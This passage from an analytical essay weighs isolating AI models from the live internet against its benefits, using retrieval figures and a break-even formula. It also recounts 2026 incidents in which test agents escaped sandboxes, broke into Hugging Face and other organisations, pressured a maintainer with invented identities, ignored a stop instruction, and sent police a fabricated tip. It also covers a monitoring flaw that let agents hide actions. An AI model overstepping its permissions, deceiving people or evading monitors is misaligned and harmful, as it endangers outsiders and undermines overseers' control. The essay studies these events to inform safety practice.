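Training might require more connection than answering. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that small agents trained on stored or simulated pages consistently did worse than those trained with live search. But separate teams built those agents, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap. *OffSeeker* (2026) reports strong results on six research tests from a model of similar size trained entirely offline. WebGPT's main critic worried most about training on the live internet, and it's still unclear whether developers need to train models that way.

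### What the separable gains imply for isolation

For any set of questions, the share of the gain that survives without a live connection is

S = (accuracy with stored documents − closed-book accuracy) / (accuracy with live search − closed-book accuracy)

In Xie and colleagues' test, searching mostly stored documents added 13.3 points on answerable questions, and the live web added another 0.9. If the six models tested with both were typical, the mostly stored documents provided about 94% of the total gain from search. For the questions in *LiveBrowseComp*, a corpus more than 90 days old would provide almost none of the gain.

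Isolation, in the narrow sense of cutting a system off from the world, loses only the part of the gain that requires an outside connection. The rest of the gain is an argument against making a model answer from memory, which is a separate decision. In 2022, WebGPT's defender proposed a trade-off between a smart isolated model and a weaker connected one, but the 30-billion-parameter model in *CORE* suggests another option, a weaker model that is isolated but has a library.

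A model can search without sending anything out if its developer runs the index privately, though live browsing and searching a provider's index do send data out. The ClimbMix index used in CMASS takes up 559 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) describes a filtered collection of web text that a developer can search with half a terabyte of memory. Its simplest version improved scores on reasoning tests by an average of 8.1%. According to *DS SERVE* (2026), private search of this kind can outperform commercial search engines on long queries, which those engines handle poorly.

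A private library weakens isolation for anyone who, like the critic in the 2022 exchange, also wants to limit what a model knows. For them, most of the risk comes from the documents, so the lack of an outside connection removes only part of it. But current models have already trained on much of the same text, so a library adds less to their knowledge than it would for a model deliberately kept ignorant.

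Stored copies also go stale unless the developer updates them. Updates can run in one direction, from the web to the library, so they don't give the model a way to act on anything outside, but they let in new falsehoods and planted instructions. Monthly updates leave time to screen the pages, but the model can't answer questions about the latest news. Hourly updates provide most of the freshness of live search, along with most of its exposure to planted pages.

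The strongest reply is that the most useful work requires action. A model that can't send anything out can't book a hotel room, however accurate its information. This is a serious loss of usefulness, but figures on fabrication don't measure it.

Some valuable work also needs less action on the outside world than one might expect. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave agents 4 to 18 hours for engineering tasks such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. The agents could search a copy of the web dated 1 October 2026 but had no other network access and couldn't download software or data. Claude Fable 5.2 got the highest score, 54.6% on a scale where 0% is the starting solution and 100% is an estimate of what is attainable. The researchers didn't repeat the test with live access, so the results don't show how much the restriction lowered scores.

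In these tasks the agent hands over a file, and a person can inspect it before anyone builds the aircraft or installs the program. That keeps the model from acting directly, but it leaves the reviewer with a lot to check. The agents' solutions scored an average of 18 points higher on cases the agents could test themselves than on hidden ones. A reviewer who relied on the agent's own tests would often approve work that was worse than it looked.

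## Whether the balance shifts as models grow more capable

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes without search, so connecting it prevents fewer false answers, and it can do more damage through the connection. If nothing else changed, the benefits of live access would steadily shrink relative to its risks as models improved, as the third view of isolation predicts. Events in 2026 confirmed the prediction about danger. The prediction about benefits holds for simple facts but not for some harder work, where stronger models benefit more from their tools.

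### The break-even probability

Connecting a system is worthwhile as long as the errors it prevents cost more than the harm its actions add. If all of that harm comes from incidents, meaning harmful actions outside the system, the break-even probability is the highest chance of an incident at which access still pays for itself over a given amount of work:

p* = (errors prevented × cost per error) / damage per incident

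In OpenAI's tests on biographies, browsing prevented 185 errors per 1,000 claims for o3 and 27 for GPT-5-thinking. To show how the formula works, suppose that each error costs someone $1 and each incident does $1 million of damage. Both amounts are invented.

| Model | Errors prevented per 1,000 claims | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 185 | 1.9 in 10,000 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 27 | 2.7 in 100,000 |

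With these figures, access breaks even at one incident in about 5,400 batches of 1,000 claims for o3, and one in about 37,000 for GPT-5-thinking. If the stronger model's incidents also did ten times as much damage, its break-even probability would drop to 2.7 in a million per batch, and its connection would have to be nearly 70 times as safe as o3's to break even.

The kind of question can matter more than the model. When OpenAI asked o3 about general concepts instead of people, browsing prevented only 14 errors per 1,000 claims. That gives a break-even probability of 1.4 in 100,000, lower than GPT-5-thinking's for biographies.

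The formula assumes that an isolated system causes no incidents, although isolation can fail. The probability should instead be the increase in the chance of an incident from connecting the system, which would be small if the system could get out anyway. The calculation also compares browsing with no search. In Xie and colleagues' test, a set of mostly stored documents provided about 94% of the gain from search. If such documents provided the same share for GPT-5-thinking, live access would prevent only about 1.6 more errors per 1,000 claims, and its break-even probability would be 1.6 in a million.

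An average figure for damage hides rare catastrophes. If one incident in a thousand cost $10 billion, the average would be $10 million even if the other 999 did no damage. Users and developers also gain from a connected model while much of the damage may fall on outsiders, so a company that counts only its own losses will connect its models too readily.

Safeguards can lower the probability of an incident, but they cost money. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers. The formula counts only errors prevented, but a connected model may also do work that an isolated one can't.

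### Where stronger models gain less from tools, and where they gain more

A model that remembers more facts from training has less need to search for them, which explains most of the fall from 185 errors prevented to 27. Losing a tool may also do less harm than it used to. When OpenAI switched off its models' browsing tools or made them return errors, the older o3 gave deceptive answers, such as invented information, in 61% of cases, and GPT-5-thinking did so in 11%. OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5-thinking in training for admitting when it couldn't complete a task, so the improvement probably comes as much from that training as from greater ability.

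On some tests, the measured benefit of tools is almost certain to shrink as models improve. OpenAI (2025) reported that o4-mini solved 99.5% of the problems in AIME 2025, a school mathematics contest, when it could use a Python interpreter. It cautioned against comparing that score with those of models without tools, because a computer makes the contest considerably easier. A stronger model with the same interpreter could gain at most another half a percentage point, so the interpreter's measured benefit will fall as models solve more of the problems unaided.

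A more capable model can gain more from search than a weaker one did if people ask it harder questions. In Fan and colleagues' test on medical guidelines, search prevented 564 faulty claims per 1,000 for Claude Opus 4.5, three times as many as browsing prevented for o3 on biographies. At the same invented costs, the break-even probability would be 5.6 in 10,000. This overstates the benefit because the test counted true claims with the wrong source as faulty, and a wrong source usually does less harm than a wrong dose.

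Better memory can't help a model with events that happened after its training. Retrieval also still helps with older facts, since even GPT-6.1 Sol did much better in *CMASS* with a frozen corpus than from memory.

Tools matter most when the task is to do something rather than answer a question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish AI research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them.

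OpenAI didn't run the same agents without tools, but the result for many of these tasks is easy to guess, since a model that can only write text can't launch a training run. On such work, how much a model accomplishes with tools depends on its ability, but without them even a strong model accomplishes nothing. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These are large sacrifices, even if people who build the agents are unusually enthusiastic about them.

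This makes a strong case for tool access and a weaker one for live internet access, because much of the work takes place on a company's own computers, and the agents in *OWE-Bench* did long engineering tasks with only a stored copy of the web. The gain is also mainly in usefulness, since an agent that finishes twice as many tasks doesn't necessarily make fewer false statements about them.

### Incidents during tests and training

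The most serious known incident took place in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models had fewer safeguards than its products, and OpenAI had intended to keep them off the internet. Running as agents, they got online, gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. An unreleased research model did most of this, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

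The agents were looking for solutions to the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the break-in, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. OpenAI's records cast doubt on Fortune's conclusion that the AI didn't know it was hacking. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the access was arguably unauthorized but went ahead anyway, while others called it unethical and refused to take part.

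The break-in didn't help the agents. Most already had the answer that OpenAI's test required. They carried on because they had read about a public version of the test that, unlike OpenAI's, also checked how a model had found its answer.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during evaluations. Two days earlier, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had discovered another case. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the internet.

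In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases the outcome had depended on an alert person, and that no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so no agent had to escape from anything. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls such actions "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants wishes too literally.

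| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. So the true difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could be smaller than nine runs to one.

All these cases involved tests of hacking, but in October Anthropic reported others that didn't. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes how Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's online tool for scientific analysis, found a flaw in the tool and ran commands on the university's server. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted an online form after being told to stop before submitting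 it. In another run, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, but a spam filter caught the message.

The police tip is a rare example of a fabrication leading directly to an action. Without a connection, it would only have been a false statement in a test log. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the ones it reported on 30 July and 9 September, and said they had minimal real-world effects.

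By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI is still searching its records for similar activity.

### Pauses and offline training

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August to secure its research systems. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get out of an environment that OpenAI had meant to be offline, and it reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, so the pause also covered OpenAI's own use of these models as agents.

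The pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that a few connections remained for purposes such as logging and authentication, and that the agents found weaknesses in almost every one. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and said that none of the routes would have been trivial to exploit without its monitors noticing.

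OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, announced that the company would train its most advanced models with a stored copy of the web instead of live internet access. OpenAI says that training and most testing don't need the live internet, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

Anthropic had made a similar decision two weeks earlier. It restricted live access across its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. It also moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others.

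OpenAI now trains its best models under roughly the same severe restrictions that Hilton thought would hinder research too much. It has acknowledged significant costs and delays but evidently considers them bearable. It hasn't published a comparison of models trained on the stored copy with models trained on live pages, so it's unclear how much ability, if any, the models lose by training on the stored copy.

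These limits apply mainly before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's behavior. Once OpenAI has evidence that a model behaves well, it gives the model more access and relies more on the model's training and on controls in the surrounding software. Staff can then let the model use the wider internet and the company's messages and code, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The article also describes a new emergency control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

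The WebGPT team wanted stronger evidence of safety to be required before more capable models get web access. OpenAI has adopted something close to that for training, but its released products still browse the web, so the stored copy of the web protects outsiders only during a model's development.

### Escapes from isolation and tests without it

Opponents of isolation can fairly point out that it failed. OpenAI intended both the July agents and the September model to be offline. In July it also left out other safeguards, partly because it trusted the sandbox. WebGPT's defender warned of this false confidence in 2022.

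But AISI's agents could act on the live internet because AISI had given them a connection to download software for the task. They did not try to break out of their sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. If the sandbox had been offline, the 19 actions could not have reached anyone, unless the agents had then started looking for a way out. AISI now plans to limit where agents can connect during these tests, as it already did in its others, and to require a reason for any internet access.

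Isolation is most useful for models that are capable enough to do serious damage online but not capable enough to get out of a sandbox. The July agents could get out of the sandbox OpenAI had at the time. A better sandbox can contain more capable models, but OpenAI's attacks on its own systems show that improving one takes continual work, since its strongest models kept finding new ways out. The attacks also show that a developer can use a capable model to find the holes before another model does.

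OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. The usual argument for several layers of protection is that their failure rates multiply. If a sandbox fails once in 100 attempts and a monitor misses one escape in ten, only one attempt in 1,000 should succeed unnoticed. That holds only if the two failures are independent, but a model skilled enough to break out of a sandbox may also be able to disable a monitor. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither group has verified this.

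It also matters whether people notice warning signs and act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams had seen unauthorized internet access in late May. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That system was improved with hindsight, so it may give less warning of an unfamiliar incident.

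Ordinary use differs from these tests, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often its research model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of hacking test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT.

A large drop in the rate of misbehavior can still leave many incidents if use is widespread. Suppose a model misbehaves in one test run out of 100, and safeguards cut this to one in 10,000. A million uses of the same kind would still produce about 100 incidents. Most people don't ask a chatbot to solve an impossible hacking problem, so the rate in ordinary use should be far lower. But it may not be zero, because some of Anthropic's October cases began with routine tasks such as using a scientific tool or filling in a form.

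### Capability, training and configuration

Companies had run hacking tests with safeguards off for some time, so it isn't obvious why so many incidents came to light within a few months. The models had become more capable, their training had changed, and some of the tests were badly set up.

AISI's results suggest that the setup alone can't explain the agents' actions. All seven models faced the same two simulated networks with internet access, and one model took 17 of the 19 actions. But the setup made things worse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the permitted scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to use the open internet for attacks or deception, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. It admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more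 capable.

Impossible tasks played a similar part at OpenAI. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198. Earlier models would probably have given up. In an article about a model built for long tasks, OpenAI explains that previous models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, while the new one often kept trying.

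That persistence is partly what developers want, since it lets an agent finish a long task, and partly a result of what training rewards. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the research model and found that the model searched for hidden files and probed the limits of its tools more often as the run went on, and that the training sometimes rewarded this. Unauthorized messages between agents also became more common, which OpenAI thinks grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. Anthropic has also found training tasks that rewarded models for getting around restrictions on their tools, and is fixing or removing them.

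A model usually also becomes more capable during a training run, so OpenAI's figures don't fully separate what the model could do from what it had learned to try. Haiku 4.5's form suggests that a model needs no exceptional ability to ignore an instruction, but breaking into a company takes far more skill. Training therefore seems to explain many of the attempts, while capability explains why some succeeded, and the setup determined whether anything blocked them.

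The hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured shows that developers can lower the probability of an incident without building weaker models or isolating them. GPT-5-thinking's break-even probability on biographies is about a seventh of o3's, but safeguards that made incidents 100 times less likely would more than make up for that. Access would still be worthwhile even if each incident did up to 15 times as much damage. The hundredfold figure comes from OpenAI's own measurement on one hacking test, so developers shouldn't count on the same margin when a model encounters a malicious web page or a task that nobody thought to test.
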